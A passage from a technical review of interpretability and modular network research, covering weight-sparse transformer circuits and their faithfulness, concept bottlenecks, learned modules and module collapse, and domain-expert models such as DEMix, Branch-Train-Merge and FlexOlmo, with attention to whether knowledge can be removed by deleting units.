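$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\tau_i>0],$$

where the sum counts the remaining nodes and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping one. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so backpropagation uses a smooth curve in its place. The search usually aims for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

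At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuits passed an isolation test. They also passed the reverse test, in which Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes and performance on the task collapsed.

### How one circuit closes a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. One sparse model chooses the matching closing quote in two steps, using 12 nodes and 9 edges.

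In the first step, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects a quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type.

In the second step, an attention head in a later layer brings this record forward. For each earlier token $i$, the head computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. For the current token it computes a query $q$, and it outputs an average of the values,

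$$\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{q k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q k_j}}.$$

The key comes from the quote detector, the value comes from the type neuron, and the query is roughly constant, so nearly all the attention weight goes to the opening quote. In a made-up example where $qk_i$ is 8 at the quote and 0 at 20 other tokens, the quote receives 99% of the weight. The output is positive if that quote is double and negative if it is single, and its sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

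Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict the model's mistakes from its mechanism. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text grows, so they predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat. Both the circuit and the whole model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar capability. An unmatched bracket in a code comment caused the opposite error. Sparse training made the algorithm readable enough to reveal this weakness, but the algorithm still doesn't generalise to longer lists.

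### The price in compute and capability

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable capability. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply matrices in solid blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second this way, compared with about 60 trillion by other methods. It can't use the faster method efficiently when nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the most advanced models.

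At a fixed model size, using fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still hard. Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Training sparse or readable units would be harder to justify if ordinary neurons were already good enough. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. MLP neurons are therefore a reasonable starting point for tracing circuits, but a sparse description can still include neurons that serve several functions.

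### Whether the circuit belongs to the model

A small circuit that can do a task may not be the one the whole network uses. Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The sparse models had 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. Their circuits were again smaller than the dense model's on two tasks, but the advantage was weaker on a third.

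Drori then gave the search an absurd task in which the correct next word after a prompt such as "when leo went to the woods" was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed this rule with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, where the correct words were "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. By choosing which nodes to remove, the search can evidently create behaviour that the network never had.

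Nodes also changed roles after pruning. One attention head attended to the name in the whole model but spread its attention evenly over the prompt in the pruned circuit. A node that responded to male names in the whole model responded to female names in the pruned one.

The clearest mismatch came from sentences with two people, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". All the prompts used for pruning paired a male and a female name, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. The whole model got 81% of same-gender pairs right, so it can't have been using the second rule. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that failed almost completely on same-gender pairs.

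Normalisation partly explains this. Transformer layers rescale their input to a standard size, so when pruning removes most of the nodes' output, the next layer amplifies what remains. When Drori held the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger but still did not reliably generalise like the model.

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The experiments also set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average, which made circuits smaller and, Drori suspects, less faithful. Gao and colleagues' reverse test offers some reassurance, since nodes whose removal breaks a task do matter to the whole model, though they might do something different there than in the circuit. A commenter on Drori's post proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch back on to raise the loss as much as possible.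 A circuit that works only because certain nodes are missing would fail this test.

Methods for interpreting trained models have a similar problem. Cross-layer transcoders replace a model's MLP layers with sparse features that researchers can trace. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, these transcoders can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations with the same output.

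### Testing one weight at a time

Removing a single weight leaves the rest of the model in place, so it gives the other nodes little opportunity to take on new roles. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used this to ask whether a person could describe when each weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short programs that pick out such tokens. They then restored the weight only at the tokens that a program had picked. If $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored at those tokens, the program's recovery is

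$$\frac{L_\varnothing-L_f}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

A weight passes if the best program picks no more than half of the tokens, restoring the weight at those tokens recovers at least 75% of the effect, and restoring it at all other tokens recovers at most 25%. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model passes with a program that picks the words "import" and "from". Restoring the weight at those words recovers all of the effect, and restoring it elsewhere recovers none.

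The table gives the share of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed when tested on new text. The stricter test requires a reliably high average over ten new samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, 70 million parameters | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights fail even in the sparse models. The exact rates are uncertain because they changed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the programs, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Dense weights are harder to test because their individual effects are smaller, and the Pythia sample contained no weights with a large effect. Some weights may fail because the programs examine only nearby tokens and can't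 express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person".

The test shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. It is still useful for control because the effect recovered outside the chosen tokens measures side effects. Ablating a weight that passes the test does most of its damage where the description predicts.

### Earlier designs and the ways around them

The main objection to readable units is that a network can carry the same information somewhere else. An earlier attempt at Anthropic ran into this problem. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function of the MLP with

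$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

where the softmax turns the list of activations into positive shares that add up to one. Large activations suppress small ones, so $(4,1,4,1)$ becomes roughly $(2,0,2,0)$. A feature concentrated in one neuron passes almost unchanged, while one spread over four equal neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, with a smaller gain in the largest models.

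On its own, the change made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it removed this loss in performance, but normalisation can also restore features that the softmax has suppressed. For example, SoLU shrinks $(1,-1,1,-1)$ to about $(0.44,-0.06,0.44,-0.06)$, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives $(1,-1,1,-1)$ again. Elhage and colleagues read the neurons before this step, where suppressed features appear as small values that look unimportant. They found theoretical and empirical evidence that features are hidden in this way, and they took the results as moderate evidence for superposition. They still considered SoLU a net gain because it let them understand more neurons.

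*Codebook Features* (2023) addresses the problem of small activations by making the units discrete. It replaces the output of an attention head or MLP layer with a combination of a few vectors from a fixed list, the codebook. A feature can't be encoded in a faint activation of an unselected code, but it can still be encoded in a combination of codes. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 can convey about 91 bits, far more than a label for any one code describes. The codebooks constrain what a component adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the MLP layers can still write ordinary vectors to the stream.

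Experts are another kind of unit, but a standard expert is large enough to hold many subjects. Monet (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses very many small experts, each intended to have one meaning. Smaller experts could make removal more precise, but a developer removing a whole subject would have to find all the experts involved. Ordinary MoE training may already provide part of the benefit. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that a classifier using one neuron inside an expert often identifies a concept almost as well as a classifier using several, while classifiers using a single neuron from a dense model do worse. The scores cover only the concepts tested, so the neuron may also respond to others.

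Concept-bottleneck models contain a layer in which each neuron learns a concept that people named in advance, and the output depends on the neurons in that layer. The usual obstacle is getting labels for the concepts, which one earlier text classifier got from GPT-4. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) presents a method that does not need GPT-4 and scales to classification data sets of more than 500,000 examples.

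A neuron trained to represent a named concept can also carry other information. Suppose a model classifies restaurant reviews, and one neuron scores complaints about service from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.71 and 0.73 mean nearly the same to a reader, but the network could use the difference to record whether the review mentions the food. Researchers call this leakage, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites four papers with the word in their titles. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes these small differences, but the neuron may still switch on for reviews without any complaint if that improves the classification. Leakage is harder to prevent in models that write text. A short list of concepts can't determine the next word, so the model needs additional units, which can store the named concepts as well. If they do, setting a concept neuron to zero leaves the concept available to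 the rest of the network.

Weight sparsity leaves fewer such routes because it applies to every layer and to the token embeddings. Gao and colleagues' models have one deliberate exception, a dense table that adds a fixed score for each possible next token based on the current token. The table is easy to interpret because it holds only the frequencies of token pairs. In the sparse part, however, the size of a node's activation also carries information. The bracket-counting circuit records nesting depth this way, so labelling its node "inside a list" would miss part of what it does. Gao and colleagues also found concepts spread across several nodes that had other functions, especially in more complex tasks, though much less than in dense models.

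### Changing a unit by hand

If a unit represents a concept, changing its activation should change the output accordingly. Gao and colleagues tested this on a dense model. They trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, between its activations and the dense model's at each layer. In the sparse model they found a channel that records the type of quote. They computed how its activation differs between a single-quoted and a double-quoted string, and used the bridge to add the corresponding change to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

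In the other test, Gao and colleagues used a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as `if` or `while`, which should end in a colon. The change made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, where Python doesn't allow one, but the effect was weaker. They say the weaker effect is consistent with only partly editing what the dense model represents.

Both tests measured whether the intended token became more likely, not how the same changes affect other code. In the sparse models, the connections partly indicate how far side effects could reach. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. For bracket counting, six channels have 283 edges. Some nodes keep one meaning across the whole training set. One attention node in the string circuit, which Gao and colleagues picked for its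 clarity, is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Other nodes respond to more than one thing, so changing them could disturb unrelated behaviour.

Gao and colleagues did not test how easily a model relearns a behaviour after they ablate its circuit. A behaviour that depends on nine edges is easy to delete, but it might be just as easy to relearn, since fine-tuning would need to rebuild only a few connections.

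## Networks that learn their own modules

A developer can build a network from several larger modules instead of making single weights or neurons readable, and add a selector that sets how much each module contributes to an answer. Training adjusts the modules and the selector together, and nobody specifies what any module is for. Developers hope that each module will learn one reusable sub-task, so that the network can solve new problems by recombining its modules. *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization* (2018) gave this idea some early support. It reported that a learner that composed its own modules generalised to new combinations much better than learners without modules. Later studies used tasks with a known structure and found that training often fails to find the right modules.

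### How a few modules take all the data

Most of these networks compute

$$\hat y=\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\,\hat y_m(x),$$

where $\hat y_m(x)$ is the output of module $m$ and $p_m$ is the weight that the selector gives it for this input. The weights add up to one. In a mixture of experts, all but a few of them are zero.

The selector cannot learn where to send an input until the modules differ, and nothing makes the modules differ until the selector treats them differently. The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this a "chicken and egg" problem and notes that each has to learn while the other keeps changing.

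A small early advantage can decide which modules get used, because the gradient that reaches module $m$ is multiplied by its weight, $p_m$. Suppose the right answer is 10, and two modules with weights 0.6 and 0.4 output 6 and 4, for a combined answer of 5.2. The error signal at the first module's output is 1.5 times as large as at the second's, so the first module improves faster. Its output is also closer to the right answer, so the gradient shifts the selector's weight towards it. On the next similar example, the first module starts with a better answer and a larger weight. If the selector uses only the highest-scoring module, the second gets no gradient and cannot catch up. This process can lead to module collapse, in which a few modules receive nearly all the data and the rest go unused.

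Collapse is easy to detect. With $R$ equally common sub-tasks and $R$ modules, one measure is $1-R\min_m p(m)$, where $p(m)$ is the average weight of module $m$ over all the data. It is 0 if all modules have the same average weight and 1 if some module is never used. A load-balancing penalty can keep this number low, but modules can be used equally without specialising. A selector that picked modules uniformly at random would score 0, although every module would have to learn every sub-task.

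### What perfect specialisation would be worth

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured collapse and specialisation separately on synthetic tasks. In the simplest task, each example had two random inputs and a label $c$ that specified which of $R$ rules applied. The correct output was $\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$, with a different $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each rule. In the versions for attention layers and recurrent networks, the rule could change from one token to the next. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32. Every modular network had as many modules as rules, so perfect specialisation meant one module per rule.

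They compared four designs:

- The monolithic network has no modules and receives the inputs and the rule label together.
- The modular network learns its selection weights from the inputs and the label.
- A variant of the modular network learns its selection weights from the label alone, so the inputs cannot distract it.
- In the perfectly specialised network, the label directly switches on the module reserved for that rule.

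Across about 20,000 trained models, the perfectly specialised network performed best most often and also learned faster. The ordinary modular network usually beat the monolithic one, but only by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic network did about as well or better. Specialisation helped most when there were many rules, but training was also worst at producing it then. As the number of rules grew, collapse increased and the modules matched the rules less closely. Choosing modules by the label alone improved performance, but the modules specialised only slightly better.

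The modular network can represent every function that the perfectly specialised one can, so this gap comes from the solutions training found, not from a lack of capacity. Better training might close some of the gap, because Mittal and colleagues did not tune hyperparameters and only suggested load balancing as a remedy. The results also provide little evidence about compositional generalisation, because the out-of-distribution tests used inputs with a larger variance or longer sequences, not new combinations of rules.

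The perfectly specialised network has a label for every example, an advantage that a developer can sometimes reproduce. Roland and colleagues do this at a larger scale, using the data labels instead of a learned router to select modules.

### Whether ordinary networks reuse their weights

Ordinary networks would not need a selector if they formed reusable modules on their own. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for such modules by learning masks over the weights of a trained network. Their method resembles Gao and colleagues' circuit search, but it keeps or removes individual weights instead of nodes. They trained each mask on one sub-task, with a penalty for keeping weights, and the weights that remained were the module for that sub-task. Inverting the mask removes that module and keeps the other weights.

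Researchers tested whether networks had two properties of a modular network, using different weights for different functions and reusing the same weights whenever they perform the same function. The networks tended to have the first property but not the second.

To test for the first property, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, using the same input and output units for both operations. The two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than at the input and output. To test for the second, networks computed two sums modulo 100, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each. A single adder could have computed both. The table shows average accuracy after masking, where guessing would give 1%. The LSTM, a recurrent network, received both pairs together, while the feedforward network received one pair at a time.

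| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Only the module for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | Everything else | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | Only the module for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | Everything else | 2% | 100% |

Both networks had learned addition twice, so deleting the adder for $a+b$ would leave the other one working. An ablation that stops a network from adding on one kind of input therefore does not show that the network can no longer add.

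Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a shared adder needs both pairs of numbers in the same internal format. In an ordinary network, the weights that carry information also transform it, and training rarely finds weights that carry it unchanged. Spare capacity also removes the pressure to share weights. When a network learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, it shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones.

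Csordás and colleagues then tested whether this lack of reuse extends to rules that govern many combinations. They used SCAN, a data set of commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into sequences of actions. They trained networks on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" never appeared with other words. The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, and in an LSTM the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the action "jump". They concluded that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of a general rule. Performance also dropped on a data set of school mathematics when they trained the masks on easy problems and tested on hard ones.

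The evidence for two adders is stronger than the evidence about rules. Inverting the mask for one sum left the other sum almost intact, which directly shows the two modules were independent. The SCAN result depends on how well a pruned network represents the original, and Drori's later experiments with sparse transformers showed that pruning can find a circuit the whole model does not use. A network with a general rule might also contain a smaller, less general solution, and the penalty would lead pruning to keep that solution instead of the rule.

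Csordás and colleagues also tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a mask on all the classes but one, and the mask removed the weights that only the missing class needed. Accuracy on that class fell sharply, while accuracy on the others barely changed. With the airplane weights removed, the classifier often labeled airplanes as birds or ships, probably because photographs of all three tend to have blue backgrounds. Ordinary training therefore gives some classes weights of their own, but doesn't put them in a module chosen in advance.

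### When training has to find the right modules

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, worked out which training tasks force a network to find the underlying modules. A teacher network produces the data and a student network learns from it. The teacher has $M$ modules, each of them a set of weights $\Theta_m$, and for a given task it uses the weights

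$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}z_m\Theta_m.$$

The list $z$ defines the task, and most of its entries are zero. The teacher is a simple hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. It mixes the modules' weights, whereas the networks of Mittal and colleagues mix the modules' outputs. The student has the same design but receives only inputs and answers, so it must infer its own list for each task.

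Suppose the student fits every training task perfectly. Schug and colleagues prove that it will then also solve every new combination of modules, provided that some technical assumptions and three main conditions hold:

- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The tasks connect all the modules, so that no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest.
- The student has the same number of modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

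An example with six modules shows why connection matters. Suppose the training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The student has trained on every module but can still fail on a task that combines 1 and 6. The order of hidden neurons in a network is arbitrary, so the student may have arranged them one way for modules 1 to 3 and another way for modules 4 to 6. Adding the weights of modules 1 and 6 would then mix unrelated neurons. Training tasks that combine modules 3 and 4 remove this problem because they force both groups into the same order.

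Each pair needs only three randomly drawn tasks, so the five pairs above require 15. A chain that connects 20 modules has 19 pairs and requires 57 tasks, although the modules have more than a million possible subsets. However, the theorem assumes unlimited data for each task, and it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach a perfect fit.

Schug and colleagues used limited data to compare hypernetworks with two common designs that have no modules, ANIL and MAML. ANIL shares its features across tasks and learns a new output layer for each one, while MAML learns starting weights that it can quickly adapt to a new task. Only the hypernetworks were accurate on unseen combinations of modules. This advantage depended on the conditions in the theorem. When one module was missing from training, the hypernetworks did worse than ANIL and MAML. They also generalised poorly when every training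 task used exactly one module, because such tasks never connect the modules.

The condition on size is hard to meet in practice, because nobody knows how many modules the data contains and networks are usually larger than necessary. A slightly oversized student did better because it was easier to train. But for tasks that only switch modules on or off, recovery became noticeably worse once the student had more than eight times as many hidden neurons or more than twice as many modules as the teacher. Adjusting weight decay did not fix this. When tasks could mix modules in any proportion, extra size did no apparent harm. Performance also fell when a new task combined more modules than any training task had, and the amount of data required grew unfavourably with the number of modules.

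Hypernetworks also did better than ANIL and MAML in two simple grid worlds, where an agent's preferences or goals were made of parts that appeared in new combinations. These tests no longer rely on the student and the data having the same mathematical form, but they are still synthetic, and the researchers chose the parts.

Even a perfect student may be of little use for removing a skill. The theorem guarantees only that the student's modules are linear mixtures of the teacher's, so one student module can contain a little of all six. The student can solve every combination by undoing the mixture, but deleting one of its modules could damage every skill and fully remove none. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes hypernetwork modules in general as "entangled" because one generator produces them all. They therefore do not meet the strong definition of modularity, which requires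 modules to be autonomous.

Real data is rarely compositional throughout, which is a further obstacle. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) tested linear networks on inputs that had a compositional part, which was enough to generalise from, and other parts that did not follow the pattern. The networks did not learn to rely on the compositional part alone and failed to generalise systematically.

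### How much data modules save

Modules can also reduce the amount of data a network needs. Suppose a function has five inputs, each with ten distinguishable values. A network that assumes nothing about the function may have to learn the output for each of 100,000 combinations. If the function is a sum of five parts that each depend on one input, there are only 50 values to learn.

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, developed this idea into a theory. Their modular network is

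$$\hat y(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\hat y_j(U_j^{\top}x),$$

where $x$ has $m$ dimensions and $U_j$ reduces it to the few that module $j$ reads. For an ordinary network, the number of examples needed to reach a given error grows exponentially with $m$. For a modular network trained on a task with the same structure, the theory predicts that the number does not depend on $m$ at all. To get these results, Boopathy and colleagues treat each network as a linear function of its parameters, a common simplification that real networks do not satisfy.

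The saving depends on finding the right $U_j$, which ordinary training does badly. On a task that adds up sine waves in different directions, a modular network with random starting weights did worse than a monolithic one. Boopathy and colleagues therefore choose the starting values of the $U_j$ in a separate step before normal training. They look for directions in which small weights can fit the training data, assuming that the wrong directions would need larger weights. With this step, the modules lined up closely with the true directions, and the modular network needed less data than either the monolithic network or the modular one with random starting weights. The number of examples needed still grew with $m$, contrary to the theory. They attribute this growth to the difficulty of optimising modular networks in high dimensions.

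The benefit of the extra step is less clear on a harder version of the task, in which each module responds to the distance from a point. The average test loss was 1.30 for the monolithic network, 0.56 for the modular network without the step and 0.39 with it. The last two figures have standard errors of 0.14 and 0.10 over five trials, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The gap between either modular network and the monolithic one is much larger.

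Boopathy and colleagues also combined several CIFAR-10 photographs into one input and had the network classify each one. Their method was more accurate than both baselines and could classify combinations of classes that were missing from training. Although the photographs are real, the task's division into parts is artificial. Each photograph has its own section of the input and its own answer, so the correct modules are much more obvious than they would be in ordinary text.

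*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (December 2025) supports the claim that the right modules help, again on synthetic functions. It compares three networks on functions of the form $\chi[\psi_1(x_1)+\psi_2(x_2)]$: a fully connected network, a bottleneck network, and a network that processes $x_1$ and $x_2$ in separate channels before combining them. The separate channels allowed the network to generalise far outside its training range. For a Gaussian bump, each channel learned a quadratic function, which is correct because the bump is the exponential of a sum of two quadratics. In this experiment, however, the researchers chose which input went to each channel, so the network did not have to discover which inputs belonged together.

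### Penalising connections between clusters

A developer can also divide an ordinary network into clusters of neurons and discourage connections between the clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found that trained networks often divide into clusters more easily than random ones but remain "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) showed that training can make small networks easier to divide without reducing their accuracy much, but neither result shows that the clusters perform different functions.

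Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested this on language models as well as small networks. They divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix $W$ into $k$ clusters each and define its clusterability as

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}.$$

$C$ is 1 if no weight connects different clusters, and around $1/k$ for random weights. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached only about 0.6 with two clusters, where random weights would give 0.5, even after an algorithm had searched for a good division. Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to minimise

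$$L=L_{\text{CE}}-\lambda C,$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$, typically 40, sets the reward for clusterability. They used four clusters of equal size and assigned neurons to them arbitrarily, because the advantage of a better initial division disappeared during training. A small transformer could learn modular addition perfectly with no weights between clusters in any component.

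To test whether the clusters specialised, Golechha and colleagues switched them off one at a time, and also ran the network with only one cluster switched on. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But the clusters of a network trained without the penalty also specialised in particular classes. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two language models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, a single cluster usually could not make a correct prediction on its own, with or without the penalty. In Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry problems, the clusters hardly specialised by type of problem. The researchers acknowledge that there may be specialisation at a level they did not examine.

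The penalty allows this result because it measures only where the large weights are. Four clusters can each do part of every task, and later layers can add up their outputs. Functions may divide between clusters only when the separation is very strong. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021) connected two dense sub-networks by a limited number of weights and found that, on a toy task, they reliably specialised only when the connections were extremely sparse.

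The penalty produced smaller circuits for recognising CIFAR-10 classes, which makes them easier to study. Part of this reduction is probably due to the network having fewer connections. With four equal clusters and $C=1$, three quarters of the entries in a weight matrix are zero, so any circuit has fewer weights to include. The baseline networks were trained without the penalty. A comparison with an equally sparse network without clusters would show whether the division itself helps.

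## Experts assigned to domains before training

In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, the perfectly specialised network did best because labels determined which module it used. Text collections often have such labels, since developers usually know whether a document came from a court archive or a medical journal. Several methods use these labels to assign text to experts during training, so no router has to learn the domains. Developers can then add or remove an expert after training, but how much knowledge is removed with an expert depends on what the experts share.

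### One expert for each source of text

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced the MLP in every transformer block with eight experts, each as large as the original MLP. Each expert belonged to one domain, meaning a source of text such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. Each training sequence was labeled with its domain and passed through that domain's expert in every block. Training on a court opinion therefore updated the legal experts but no other experts. It also updated the attention layers and token embeddings, which all domains shared.

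Text that the model meets in use may have no label or may belong to several domains. The model then weights the experts by how well each has predicted the text so far. The weight of domain $j$ is

$$p(D=j\mid x_{<t})=\frac{p(x_{<t}\mid D=j)\,p(D=j)}{\sum_k p(x_{<t}\mid D=k)\,p(D=k)},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before the current token and $p(D=j)$ is a prior estimate of how common the domain is. If two domains are equally common and the medical expert gives the text twice the probability that the legal expert does, their weights are two thirds and one third. The best results came from estimating the prior on 100 sequences of similar text.

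Gururangan and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. With 125 million parameters in use per training token, DEMix scored 17.8 on the training domains and an ordinary model scored 20.6. With 1.3 billion parameters in use, the gap was smaller, with DEMix at 13.4 and the ordinary model at 13.8. An ordinary model that received the domain's name as an extra token also scored 13.4. On eight unfamiliar domains, mixing the experts gave 17.0, about the same as an ordinary model trained on equal amounts of each training domain (17.1). Using only the best single expert gave 21.1.

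To add a domain, a developer copies the expert that best predicts the new text and trains only the copy. The rest of the model doesn't change, so it keeps what it learned from the earlier domains. Adding experts for all eight unfamiliar domains lowered the largest model's perplexity on them from 17.0 to 12.5, and perplexity on the original domains stayed at 13.4.

Removing a domain means switching off its expert. For the smallest model, Gururangan and colleagues compared this with retraining from scratch on data in which books replaced the removed domain. The table gives perplexity on each removed domain and the average over all eight.

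| Domain | All experts | Expert removed | Retrained without the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing an expert has nearly the same effect as retraining without its domain, which suggests that most domain-specific learning happened in the experts. But without its medical expert, the model still predicted medical papers better than a model that had never seen any, probably because the shared layers kept some of what they had learned from those papers. For web pages and news, removal hurt prediction more than retraining did, so part of the harm came from disrupting the model rather than from losing domain knowledge. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee forgetting because of the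 shared layers, and these figures do not show how quickly fine-tuning would restore performance on a removed domain.

### Separate copies of the whole model

*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) removes the shared layers, so every expert is a complete language model. It first trains a seed model on a body of text, then makes one copy per domain and trains each copy separately. The copies don't have to exchange updates during training, which saves time on large computer clusters. To use the experts together, a developer can mix their predictions, weighted as in DEMix, or average their parameters into a single model.

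With the same number of training updates, the largest set of experts had an average perplexity of 14.6 over 16 domains, compared with 15.6 for DEMix and 16.3 for an ordinary model. When Li and colleagues divided the text among the experts at random instead of by domain, perplexity rose to 18.9, so the gain came from specialisation and not just from more parameters.

Averaging the experts' parameters worked less well than mixing their predictions. On the training domains, an equal average of the largest experts had a perplexity of 18.0, worse than the ordinary model's 14.2. Weighting the average by each expert's relevance to the text improved this to 13.4, close to the 13.0 from mixing predictions. When the copies started from the same random parameters, without a seed phase, their averages had perplexities in the thousands. Averaging also ends the separation, because each parameter in the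 result combines several domains and no single expert can be deleted from it. Someone who kept the separate copies could still compute a new average without one of them.

Every expert inherits what the seed model learned, so deleting an expert removes its domain completely only if the seed never saw that domain. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the seed's training text and removing each domain's expert in turn. When the seed had trained on all eight domains, removal raised perplexity on the affected domain by an average of 9.4. When it had trained only on JavaScript code, the increase was 13.6, but the full set of experts was worse even before any removal, with a perplexity of 19.2 instead of 17.2. A broad seed therefore gives better experts, but the model retains more of a domain after its expert is deleted. Even if the seed never saw the domain, removal may be incomplete because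 the other experts' training text can overlap with the text to be removed.

### Joining the copies with a new router

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then combined these with the original model, which serves as a general expert, to form one MoE. In each layer, the four models' MLPs become the experts, and a new router chooses two of them for each token. The attention layers and all other parameters are averaged across the four models. Because these parts have not been trained together, the whole model is then trained on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

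The joined model averaged 47.9 on the benchmarks, against 40.7 for the original Llama-2 7B and 43.4 for the same copies combined by branch-train-merge. An ordinary model that continued training on the same data averaged 44.5. Joining the copies therefore improves performance, but it also lets text from any domain change any part of the model. Text about mathematics can change the code expert whenever the router selects that expert, and it always changes the attention layers.

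The router also stopped matching inputs to experts by their original domains. Without a load-balancing penalty, it used the math expert heavily and the code expert hardly at all. With the penalty, it used the code expert most for both code and mathematics. Grade-school arithmetic problems went mostly to the code and general experts, while harder competition problems went more to the math expert. Deleting the math expert would therefore probably leave much of the model's arithmetic ability in place. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that domain specialisation only partly survives the joint training.

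Some of this mixing seems unnecessary. In a shorter run without load balancing, Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the experts' weights during joint training, and the average score was 34.7, compared with 34.6 without freezing. Freezing prevents each expert from training on other domains' text, but the router and the attention layers still train on text from all domains.

### FlexOlmo and data that owners cannot share

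A hospital that wants to contribute to a shared model without handing over its records can't take part in joint training of this kind, which needs all the data in one place. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* so that each data owner can train an expert independently and contribute only the weights.

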